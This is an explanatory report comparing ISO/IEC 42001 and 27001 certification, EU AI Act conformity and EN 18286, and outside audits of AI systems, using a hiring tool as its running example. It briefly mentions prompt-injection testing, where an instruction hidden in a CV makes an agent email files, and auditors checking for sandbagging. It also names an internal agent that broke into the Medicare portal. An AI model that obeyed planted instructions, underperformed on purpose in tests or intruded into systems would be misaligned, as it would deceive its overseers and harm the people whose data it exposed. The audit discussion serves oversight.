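ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for protecting information. Its Annex A has 93 organisational, people, physical and technological controls, on matters such as access rights, staff screening, locked rooms and backups. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 has 38 controls, on matters such as the quality of training data, testing before release, information for users, and the division of responsibility between a company and its suppliers. One control can cover a great deal of work, so the smaller number doesn't make 42001 the easier standard. Both lists are fairly general, so a company that trains a system on ten years of old CVs, for example, has to decide for itself what "data quality" requires of them.

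The risk assessments differ too. Under 27001, the company considers what would happen if information leaked, changed or became unavailable. ISO/IEC 42001 extends the assessment to consequences for all individuals and for society. Those individuals may include people who have never heard of the AI system, such as those whose details it collects from the internet. *Auditing ISO 42001* (Jones, 2026), a consultant's comparison of the two standards, calls this extension a fundamental shift.

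ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an AI system impact assessment in addition to the risk assessment. The two overlap because the 42001 risk assessment already considers people outside the company, but Advisera points out that the impact assessment deals with likely outcomes, while a risk assessment also covers unlikely ones. Likely outcomes include the effects of a tool that works as planned. For example, a hiring tool may accurately pick people with unbroken careers, as its designers intended, but parents who took time off will still lose interviews.

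A company should use the results of its AI system impact assessment in its risk assessment. ISO/IEC 42005 gives detailed guidance on what an impact assessment should include, but a company can earn a 42001 certificate without following it.

For the same hiring tool, the two audits would involve different requests:

| Subject | Under ISO/IEC 27001 | Under ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which staff, servers and suppliers handle applicants' files? | Which AI systems are included, and does the company build, supply or use them? |
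| Risk assessment | The likely damage if someone steals, alters or blocks the files | The likely damage to applicants, the company and society if the tool ranks people badly |
| Impact assessment | Not required | A dated study of who gains and who loses, and proof that staff revised it when version 3 replaced version 2 |
| Data | Proof that only authorised staff can open the training CVs | Records of where the training CVs came from and how staff checked their quality |
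| Testing | Results of vulnerability scans, with dates of repair | The release criteria for version 3 and its test results |
| Problems in use | The log of security incidents | The log of applicants' complaints and what staff did about them |

A careful 42001 auditor may find that nobody has compared rejection rates for women and men, a comparison a 27001 auditor would have no reason to look for.

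### Neither certificate covers the model itself

Both certificates cover how an organisation manages its work within a scope it chose. Neither certifies that a model is accurate, fair or safe.

Suppose the company did measure its selection rates, and the file contains the impact ratio of 0.75 from the earlier bias audit. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum for this ratio. If the company's policy requires at least 0.8 and staff released the tool anyway, the auditor should record a nonconformity, because the company broke its own rule. If the policy allows 0.7, the same tool could pass. The auditor can still question whether the threshold is sensible given the company's impact assessment.

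Auditors also don't usually test the model. Jones expects them to check that a process for impact assessments exists, that staff follow it and that they keep the documents. He doesn't expect them to assess "all, or any" of the studies in technical detail. This doesn't fit well with his earlier statement in the same article that certification provides confidence that AI can do what it is supposed to do and that unintentional bias is minimal. His description of the audit supports the weaker conclusion that the company has an organised way of looking for such problems.

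The auditors may not see the model's code or data. A company can tell the certifier before the audit that some material, including source code and raw data, is too confidential to show. The certifier then has to decide whether it can still audit the management system adequately, and must refuse to go ahead if it can't. It can sometimes reasonably decide that it can audit a management system without seeing the code or data, but nobody could measure bias in the hiring tool that way.

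An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that an organisation complies with the law. The checklist includes a note that a management system audit "is not a legal compliance audit". A separate European standard, EN 18286, covers the EU AI Act's requirement for a quality management system.

### How to read a certificate

Automation Anywhere, a US company that sells software and AI agents for office work, publishes its 42001 certificate. The certifier A-LIGN issued it on 21 October 2025, and it expires three years later. The scope on A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) covers all AI-based automation products that the company delivers to customers, including features that run on other suppliers' models, such as those it accesses through Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

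That scope is broad, but its wording would appear to exclude a tool that Automation Anywhere's own human resources department rented to rank job applicants, because the tool wouldn't be a product delivered to customers. The certificate mentions human resources only as one of the teams that support the products.

A-LIGN also lists the company's roles, which are "AI Provider" and "AI User". In ISO's AI vocabulary, a provider supplies products or services that use AI, and a producer designs and develops them. A-LIGN doesn't list the producer role, although the scope includes "custom homegrown models". The omission may have a good explanation, since the two roles overlap, but a customer who depends on those models should ask which development controls the auditors examined. The customer can find out from the statement of applicability, which the certificate lists as version 1.2, dated 4 June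 2025.

According to its small print, the certificate "shall in no way imply" that the company's products, processes or services are certified, whether they are in scope or not. The text doesn't name an accreditation body, so a buyer who wants to know whether A-LIGN was accredited for this work would look for an accreditation mark or search the accreditation bodies' directories.

A company's two certificates can have very different scopes. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page, its 42001 management system covers consumer and business products and models, while its 27001 certificate covers its API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (July 2026) adds other products to the 27001 list, including Codex, but no consumer version of ChatGPT. The 42001 scope therefore includes personal ChatGPT accounts, but the 27001 scope, going by these lists, does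 not. At IBM, the 27001 certificate has the wider scope. Issued by Bureau Veritas, it covers IBM's development, operations, consulting and internal IT worldwide. According to IBM's announcement, its 42001 certificate covers only the management system for its Granite language models.

IBM's case also shows how easily the distinction between certifying a management system and certifying a product gets lost. In *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, Gauthier and Leist at one point correctly described the certificate as applying to the management system for Granite. They also reported that the audit took less than three months and found no nonconformities. When IBM launched Granite 4.0, it wrote that Granite had become the only open language model family to achieve the certification. TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* then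 said the models "are ISO 42001 certified". ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to bind their clients by contract not to imply that a management system certificate covers a product, but these contracts do not bind journalists.

A supplier's certificate doesn't cover its customers. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* page states that customers are not "automatically certified by association". A company that builds its hiring tool on a certified cloud service still has to manage its own use of the tool and, if it wants a certificate, get that use certified.

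### Who checks the certifiers?

An experienced information security auditor may not know what to ask about training data. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems to the general ones in ISO/IEC 17021-1. It was published on 7 July 2025 (IEC, 2025), about eight months after AWS announced its first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so the earliest certifiers worked without the final text.

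ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to have at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems. They also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems. The team as a whole must understand impact assessment, data quality, bias and the particular kind of AI in scope. One year is not much experience for judging whether a developer tests its models sensibly, although a certifier can add a technical expert to the team.

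Audit team leaders need more experience, normally including at least three audits under 42001. Few people had that in 2025, so audits under 27001 can count instead until the end of 2027. During that time, the person leading a 42001 audit may have learned the job mostly from information security audits.

The standard also limits how far certifiers can shorten an audit, which matters because they compete for clients who would like a shorter, cheaper one. The rules for calculating audit time are in a mandatory annex, according to the contents list in the final draft, iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006* (2025). A certifier can divide the total time among its team but can't reduce it. Nor can a certifier sell the same client advice on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. Certificates must identify the version of the statement of applicability and state that they don't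 authorise anyone to label products, processes or services, which explains some of the wording on Automation Anywhere's certificate.

An accreditation body checks that a certifier meets both standards. Its assessors review the certifier's procedures and watch it carry out an audit. An unaccredited firm can still sell certificates. Sigman recalls one organisation that claimed to be the first certified under 42001 before the final draft had come out. Schellman is accredited and profits when buyers insist on accreditation, but the advice is sound, because without accreditation a buyer has only the certifier's word that its auditors are competent.

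The number of accredited certifiers has grown quickly. In September 2025, UKAS, the British accreditation body, had seven certifiers close to completing its process and twelve more applying. It accredited the British Standards Institution in November, and has also accredited ISOQAR (Manufacturing Chemist, *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation*, 2026) and LRQA, according to LRQA's announcement. ANAB, the US body, recognised Schellman in 2024, then accredited DEKRA in November 2025 (DEKRA, 2025), DQS in February 2026 (DQS, 2026) and the British Standards Institution in March (BSI, 2026). Its list also includes Perry Johnson Registrars (PJR, *Perry Johnson Registrars achieves ANAB accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certification*). Italy's accreditation body has accredited Bureau Veritas (Bureau Veritas, *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, 2026), and IT Brief Australia names a certifier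 accredited by the body for Australia and New Zealand. These sources identify nine certifiers, so the world total is at least nine and probably much higher.

Certificates under 42001 are harder to count than those under 27001. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of ISO's yearly figures, lists 96,709 valid 27001 certificates covering 179,877 sites. It has no entry for 42001, so there is no comparable worldwide figure, and a buyer has reason to ask where any total in a certifier's brochure comes from. Registry listings may also omit what a certificate covers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) names the 42001 standard but not which of Anthropic's products or activities the certificate covers.

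### Certificates based on more direct tests

Some buyers want evidence about the AI system itself, and newer schemes offer to supply it.

| Scheme | What the assessor mainly examines | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How the company manages information security | Whether it controls access to applicants' files |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the company manages AI | Whether it studies the tool's effects on applicants and acts on what it finds |
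| HITRUST AI security certification | Specific security controls around a deployed AI system | Whether those controls protect the model, its data and its connections |
| AIUC-1 | Controls on an AI agent, and the agent's behaviour in tests | Whether an instruction hidden in a CV makes the agent email files to a stranger |

HITRUST is a US organisation best known for security certification in health care. It argues in *Understanding The Difference Between AI Security Assurance and AI Governance* that ISO/IEC 42001 helps to demonstrate mature governance but can't deeply validate the technical security of a deployed system. HITRUST claims that its own assessment proves whether AI systems are secure.

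HITRUST sells the alternative, so it has an interest in the comparison, but it is right about ISO/IEC 42001. Auditors for that standard examine a management system and don't have to attack any system to test it. A hospital that wants to know whether a supplier has restricted what its AI agent can reach will learn more from an assessor who checks the restriction than from one who checks that the supplier has a policy on restrictions.

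The word "proves" is too strong, because an assessor, like a penetration tester, can establish only that certain controls were in place and worked when tested. HITRUST's comparison also covers only security. A hiring tool could pass a HITRUST assessment while rejecting qualified women, a risk that ISO/IEC 42001 at least requires the company to consider.

HITRUST supports its case with a 99.41 per cent breach-free rate and the slogan "The Only Certification Proven to Work". The rate covers HITRUST-certified environments in general, not AI systems specifically, and means that roughly 6 in every 1,000 had a breach. That might be excellent or ordinary, because HITRUST doesn't give a figure for similar uncertified organisations alongside it. Even with that figure, the comparison would have the same weakness as the insurance figures for Cyber Essentials.

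AIUC-1 comes closer to testing what an AI system does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up that wants to make AI agents insurable, launched it in 2025. An auditor reviews the applicant's controls, and testers try to make the agent leak data, give harmful answers or misuse its tools. The scheme calls for new tests every three months, which suits agents better than a yearly audit because developers change them often.

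The link with insurance could help keep the tests rigorous. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes loses money if the tests miss them, whereas an ordinary certifier mostly risks its reputation. But the start-up also needs customers, and strict tests deter some of them. The best evidence of whether the tests work would be a comparison of several years of claims for certified agents and similar uncertified ones, and a scheme launched in 2025 has had little time to collect it. Until then, a buyer can ask for the test report as well as the certificate, and check which version of the agent the testers used.

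## Why is a management-system certificate not proof of compliance with the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act sets requirements for particular AI systems, while an ISO/IEC 42001 or ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers how an organisation manages its work. A company can therefore hold both certificates and still sell a hiring tool that breaks the Act. Europe now has a standard, EN 18286, for the management system that the Act requires, but following it creates a presumption of compliance with only part of the Act.

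### A product law for AI

The Act works much like the EU's laws on toys, machinery and medical devices. The European Commission's slide deck *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) counts 26 laws in this family. Legislators write "essential requirements", which describe the result a product must achieve but not the technical means of achieving it. The maker checks the product against them before selling it, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. National authorities can inspect products on sale, order a maker to withdraw one, and impose fines.

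The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use of AI. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A company that builds a hiring tool for its own recruiters is therefore a provider. An employer that rents such a tool is a deployer, with lighter duties such as following the provider's instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the tool.

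Many of the provider's duties correspond to familiar ethics principles:

| Principle | Where the Act covers it | What the provider of a hiring tool has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Article 10, data governance | Examine the training CVs for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and act on them |
| Transparency | Article 13 | Tell employers how accurate the tool is and when it is likely to misjudge people |
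| Human control | Article 14 | Design the tool so that a recruiter can understand, question and override its rankings |
| Accountability | Articles 11 and 12 | Write technical documentation, and make the tool log its operation automatically |
| Safety and security | Article 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |

Article 9 connects these duties through a risk management system that runs throughout the tool's life. The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, then deals with them in a fixed order. It first removes or reduces each risk through design as far as is technically feasible, and may not substitute a warning in the manual for a feasible design change. It then adds safeguards against the remaining risks, and finally gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

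The provider must also test the tool against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand to suit the tool's purpose, but the Act sets no maximum gap between women's and men's rejection rates.

The provider's duties continue after the sale. A "serious incident" under the Act includes a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, as well as a death or serious injury. If the provider learns that its tool has unlawfully discriminated against women, it may have to report the discrimination to a national authority, normally within 15 days.

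### Cybersecurity is one duty among several

Article 15 requires protection against outsiders who try to change a system's use, outputs or performance. It covers attacks on the model, including poisoning and evasion, as well as ordinary break-ins.

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is only partial evidence of this. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), notes that existing controls in the ISO/IEC 27000 family are probably most relevant to the infrastructure underneath an AI system. The JRC thinks attacks on the model need specific coverage. For the hiring tool, a 27001 auditor might confirm that only authorised engineers can open the training data, but not ask whether anyone has checked the data for planted CVs.

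The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements. A high-risk AI system that meets the relevant conditions in that law counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The provider must still show that the system is accurate and robust, and comply with every other article of the AI Act.

### Who checks the system?

The Act has two main conformity assessment routes for the uses on its high-risk list.

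Most providers, including those of hiring tools, use internal control, which is a first-party assessment in ISO/IEC's vocabulary. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines the technical documentation to see whether the tool meets the essential requirements, and checks that design, development and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs the EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. *ISO/IEC 42001 and EU AI Act*, published by ISACA, a professional association for auditors, points out that this route depends heavily on disciplined documentation, testing and monitoring.

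The second route requires assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority. This route currently applies only to biometric systems, such as one that picks faces out of a crowd. The notified body audits the provider's quality management system and examines the technical documentation for the particular system. It can obtain the training and test data, demand more tests, and run its own if the provider's are inadequate. If nothing else will settle a question, it can ask for access to the model itself.

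Even a biometric provider may use internal control if it has fully applied cited standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover the requirements. That option is not open yet because too few standards exist. AI in products such as medical devices follows a third path, in which the assessment under the product's own law also covers the AI Act's requirements.

Neither the 42001 certificate nor the CE mark on a hiring tool's brochure shows that an outsider has examined the tool, though a buyer could easily misread them that way. An outside certifier issues the certificate, but it covers the company's management. The provider can add the CE mark, which does concern the tool, without any outside examination. A buyer who wants independent evidence about the tool will have to ask for it separately.

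### Why the Commission turned down ISO/IEC 42001

The EU often adopts international standards to support its laws, and ISO/IEC 42001 was an obvious candidate for Article 17. The European Commission assessed it and ruled it unsuitable. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission explained that the standard and the Act use different concepts of risk and that their management systems have different objectives.

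The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. General management standards define it as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on what an organisation expects or wants to achieve. The JRC argues that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations, while standards for the Act must protect individuals.

Suppose the hiring tool wrongly rejects 60 qualified women a year. The provider's lawyers estimate a 2 per cent annual chance of a successful claim costing €500,000, so the expected loss is €10,000 a year. Retraining the model would cost €80,000, so a manager concerned only with the company's finances could reasonably leave the tool alone. Under the Act's definition, the harm is 60 lost opportunities a year, however unlikely the women are to sue.

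The contrast is less sharp for ISO/IEC 42001 than for some other standards, because its risk assessment also covers individuals and society. But a company certified under 42001 sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and can justify leaving controls out. Under the Act, a provider can't leave out human oversight, even if it judges oversight unnecessary in its risk assessment.

The Commission's slides list further problems with 42001 and a related ISO/IEC guide to AI risk, including gaps in technical coverage and limited attention to products. 42001 can still be useful to a provider. The JRC found relevant clauses in it that European standards could reuse, and the drafters of EN 18286 reused some of them.

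### What EN 18286 adds

EN 18286 comes from a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies. *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft sent out for public comment, defines "quality" as fulfilling regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The draft contrasts this with ISO 9001, the general quality standard, which also takes account of customers' expectations. A hiring tool that discriminates unlawfully lacks quality in this sense, even if the employer is delighted with how quickly it finds good candidates.

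Adam Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that this definition surprises people new to regulatory quality systems. He explains that a standard for this purpose can't leave arbitrary choices to the provider, such as which controls to select from a list, as ISO/IEC 42001 and 27001 do. Under the draft, the provider can still choose how to meet an essential requirement, by following a cited standard, another standard or its own technical solution. If it chooses either of the last two, it has to justify the choice and document objective evidence that the requirement is met.

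A company that already has a 42001 system can reuse parts of it. For example, the draft's clause on documenting nonconformities is identical to the one in 42001. But the draft's comparison of the two standards shows no 42001 counterpart for the strategy for regulatory compliance, or for the chapter that covers post-market monitoring and serious-incident reporting.

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the European Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. It is now a harmonised standard, so a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities start by assuming that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers. In its request for the AI standards, the Commission noted that the presumption applies only to requirements that a cited standard,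 or the cited part of one, covers.

Annex ZA of a harmonised standard lists those requirements. In the draft of EN 18286, the list consists of nearly all of Article 17, the Article 11 duty to prepare technical documentation, and Article 72 on monitoring after sale. Article 17 requires the quality system to include risk management, but the annex covers this only if the provider also has a risk management system that complies with Article 9. The rules on data, logs, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity are not on the list.

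A provider that follows EN 18286 properly will have a plan for meeting those other requirements and will have to keep evidence that it meets them, but it gets no presumption that the plan has worked. EN 18286 is a management-system standard, so even a certificate against it would not show that a particular hiring tool complies with the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* therefore goes too far when it says the standard "changes everything".

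### The missing standards and the new deadlines

Other standards are meant to fill the gaps. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gave their status on 10 July:

| Subject | Draft | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | In public consultation until 30 July |
| Data quality and governance (Article 10) | prEN 18284 | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |
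| Bias (supports Article 10) | prEN 18283 | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (Articles 12 to 14) | prEN 18229-1 | In public consultation until 20 August |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | In public consultation until 30 July |

The EU postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026, because these standards were delayed and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

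The new timetable is still tight. EN 18286 was cited almost nine months after its public consultation ended. At that pace, the risk management and cybersecurity standards would be cited in late April 2027, seven months before the duties begin. Counted from the start of consultation, EN 18286 took about eleven and a half months. If the bias and data standards entered consultation in September as planned, the same pace would have them cited in August or September 2027. A company that waited for them would have less than four months to examine its training data, fix any problems and write up the evidence. The committee may also need longer to agree on these standards, because bias is more contentious than quality management.

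Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the duties will apply to a system already on the EU market before the deadline only if it changes substantially afterwards. Under the Omnibus, one sale is enough to qualify the whole model for this exemption. A provider that sells version 3 of its hiring tool to one employer in November 2027 could go on selling it to others for years without a conformity assessment, provided it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer that buys a tool in 2028 should therefore ask whether the Act's requirements apply to that version, because the purchase date alone doesn't determine this.

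### Should standards bodies settle questions of rights?

One argument for using standards is that the law is vague. Parliament can require "appropriate" accuracy, but it can't write test procedures for every kind of AI or revise them each time the technology changes. Without a standard, each provider would have to guess what an authority will accept, and small companies would be least able to afford legal advice. Standards are also voluntary, so a provider with a better method can use that instead and justify it.

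Critics object that private bodies write these standards, which now cover discrimination as well as engineering questions. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors business lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about the process. It cited two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. The court held in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards. The group argues that the public should therefore be able to know who drafts the AI standards and whom they work for, and that large technology companies have too much influence.

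The European Commission replied that the work needs industry's technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the result. It cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is weak evidence of balance, because "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, and a headcount doesn't show who has time to attend every meeting and draft the text. The questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission acknowledged that it doesn't know the experts' affiliations.

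Standard-setting is also more open than the critics' picture of a closed industry club suggests. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the committee's group on inclusiveness, and an association for small businesses chairs the working group on quality and risk management. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC helped with EN 18286 from the beginning and expects it to strengthen safeguards for consumers. The Commission reviews each standard before citing it, and member states or the European Parliament can formally object afterwards. By the Commission's reasoning, the public has a right of access to a standard once it is cited, so that right should now cover EN 18286. Drafts and minutes remain confidential, although people can comment on a draft during its public consultation.

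These safeguards work better for technical questions than for political ones. Engineers can reasonably settle which events a hiring tool should log, but how many qualified women it may wrongly reject is a political question, and technical expertise gives nobody special authority to answer it. EN 18286 suggests consulting the people a system affects, but the advice is in a non-binding annex.

However, removing such questions from the standards wouldn't return them to elected politicians. The JRC expects that standards often won't be able to prescribe metrics and thresholds for each system and will instead set rules for choosing them. The provider of the hiring tool would then pick the acceptable gap and, under internal control, judge whether its own tool had met it. A published threshold, even one from an unrepresentative committee, would at least apply to every provider and give critics something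 specific to challenge. It would be better for the Commission to set the few thresholds that directly affect rights. The Act allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications" where standards are missing or inadequate, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage.

Following a standard or specification would not settle a discrimination claim, because the Act leaves existing law on employment and fundamental rights in place. A woman whom the tool rejects can still sue the employer, and the court doesn't have to accept the gap in rejection rates just because the provider followed a cited standard.

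## How far can an outside audit of an AI system be trusted?

An employer who wants independent evidence about a hiring tool usually has to ask for an audit. An audit deserves trust if the auditor used agreed criteria, had access to the relevant evidence, was competent and independent, and said clearly how confident she was in her conclusion.

An outside audit can be unreliable if it lacks clear criteria, full access or an independent auditor, even when it has the other two. An auditor who can see all of an AI tool's decisions still can't judge whether the tool is fair if nobody has defined a fair result. A skilled and independent auditor can reach the wrong answer if the vendor picks which decisions to show her. Even with good criteria and full access, an auditor may hesitate to report a bad result when the vendor is her largest client.

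### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants state their confidence at one of two levels. An ordinary audit of a company's annual accounts gives reasonable assurance. The accountant collects enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, then gives a positive opinion, for example that the accounts are fairly presented. For limited assurance, she does less work, mostly asking staff questions and looking for figures that don't fit, and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. She states her conclusion in negative form, saying that nothing has come to her attention to suggest the company's statement is false.

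Suppose the company with the hiring tool claims that a recruiter reviews every disputed rejection within five working days. For limited assurance, the accountant might ask recruiters how they handle disputes, read the written procedure and scan the log for oddities, such as a month with no disputes. For reasonable assurance, she would also compare the logged dates for a sample of disputes with the original emails, and search applicants' emails for disputes that nobody had logged.

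Neither level is a guarantee, and the accounting standards don't attach a percentage to "reasonable". An accountant can follow every rule and still believe a forged document. People outside the profession often assume that an audit rules out fraud, which auditors have never promised. Accountants call the difference between what people assume and what auditors promise the expectations gap.

AI auditors have no settled equivalent of limited and reasonable assurance, the two levels used in financial auditing. "We found no evidence of bias" could follow a week of conversations with staff or a test of 50,000 decisions, and a buyer has to read the rest of the report to find out which.

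### Four levels for frontier AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies that develop frontier models. At each higher level, the auditor relies less on the company's own claims. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they could benefit if developers adopted the proposal.

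| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says, including how it trained the model |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, full safety cases, past incidents, and staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is deliberately deceiving the auditor |
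| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and safety decisions, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus the computing hardware, through surprise inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks |

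At AAL-1, the auditor runs her own tests for dangerous abilities, does some red teaming and interviews a few key staff. She can find obvious faults, such as a model that writes working attack code under standard test methods. She would probably miss an ability that only a very skilful tester could reveal, or a second model that the company never mentioned. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Accountants word limited assurance in the same negative way. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some professions wouldn't call such a short engagement an audit.

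An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests to see whether she gets the same results. She uses her access to the model's internals to check for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly in a test. She also compares statistical signatures of the model she tested and the model customers use to check whether they differ. She can find out whether the company follows its own policy by reading release checklists and questioning staff. These checks are enough to catch carelessness and selective reporting, but a company could still hide an entire training run from her.

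The two lower levels are therefore better at finding mistakes than at finding fraud. At AAL-3, the auditor should detect most concealment, and at AAL-4 she should be able to rely on her conclusion even if a wealthy company tries hard to cheat. The idea of "very high" assurance comes from arms control, where governments verify treaties with countries they distrust. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a safety agreement between the United States and China might one day need this level of assurance.

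They also want auditors to examine whole companies, because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. A developer may have good filters on its public chatbot while its staff use an internal version with wider permissions. Or it may protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without filters. The agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was internal, so an audit of ChatGPT alone would not have covered it.

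When a company builds a product, such as a hiring tool, on another developer's language model, the product's auditor depends partly on what that developer has disclosed. Her conclusions are more credible if someone has also audited the developer.

### Why few audits go beyond the first level

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as "the peak of current practices in AI" as of December 2025. At that time, most outside evaluators could use a model only as any customer could. A few had early access, and government institutes in the UK and the United States had tried deeper access, including to some models' chains of thought. Developers took part voluntarily, under confidential contracts, and could influence an evaluation's timing, scope and publication. Some didn't name their evaluators. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report is one of the few assessments that Brundage and colleagues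 place at AAL-1, but three of the paper's co-authors work for METR.

They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors agreed on standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

The higher levels need technology that doesn't yet work well enough. To confirm that a company has no secret models, an AAL-3 auditor has to account for the computing power it used and link each large training run to a known model. This is difficult even with a cooperative company, since a developer runs many experiments at once on many thousands of chips. At AAL-4, the auditor must also consider that someone may have tampered with the chips or the monitoring equipment. Inspectors would take some chips apart, and whistleblowers could earn a reward for reporting undeclared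 computing power.

AAL-3 also requires somebody other than the developer to pay the auditors, and an oversight body to read their unredacted reports. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they labelled both dates uncertain.

### Developers' reasons for limiting access

Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors can access. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without its safeguards, and each additional person with access increases the risk of theft. To learn the worst a model could do, auditors may need a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests, which would be especially dangerous if it leaked. Privacy law can prevent a company from sharing training data, and export controls can restrict which nationalities may see technical details. An auditor who works for several developers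 might also carry one company's ideas to another, even unintentionally.

The UK government notes in its 2025 roadmap that ordinary firms, like frontier developers, worry about confidentiality, and that a firm unsure of what an auditor needs may hand over too much. Many also keep poor records of their AI systems, so they couldn't quickly produce the right evidence even if they wanted to.

These concerns are a better reason to control how an auditor sees sensitive material than to withhold it. Companies already share secrets with accountants, penetration testers and prospective buyers. In a merger, for example, a small "clean team" may study confidential files but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. An AI auditor could work at the developer's offices on the developer's computers.

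Another option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where the auditor can test a model without copying it or revealing the test questions to the developer. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

If a developer still withholds important evidence, an AI auditor can qualify its opinion or decline to give one, and explain why, as accountants do. If the auditor reports that the developer would not provide its training logs, for example, readers can ask the developer about it.

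### New York's bias audits

The main field test of compulsory AI audits is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor examine the tools every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and comply, though it might face a discrimination claim under other laws.

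The law applies only if a tool will "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could rent the same tool and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates (Wright et al., *Null Compliance*, 2024). Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

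The students found no audit report for about 95 per cent of employers, but a missing report can have an innocent explanation. Wright and colleagues list seven possibilities. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, may have decided that its tool is exempt or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have commissioned an audit and kept the results private, notified candidates by email or post, or put the documents where the students couldn't find them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider can't tell whether a missing report is a breach.

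Direct evidence supports two of these explanations. Of the 26 employers who replied when researchers contacted them, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit. One employer had also taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the search began.

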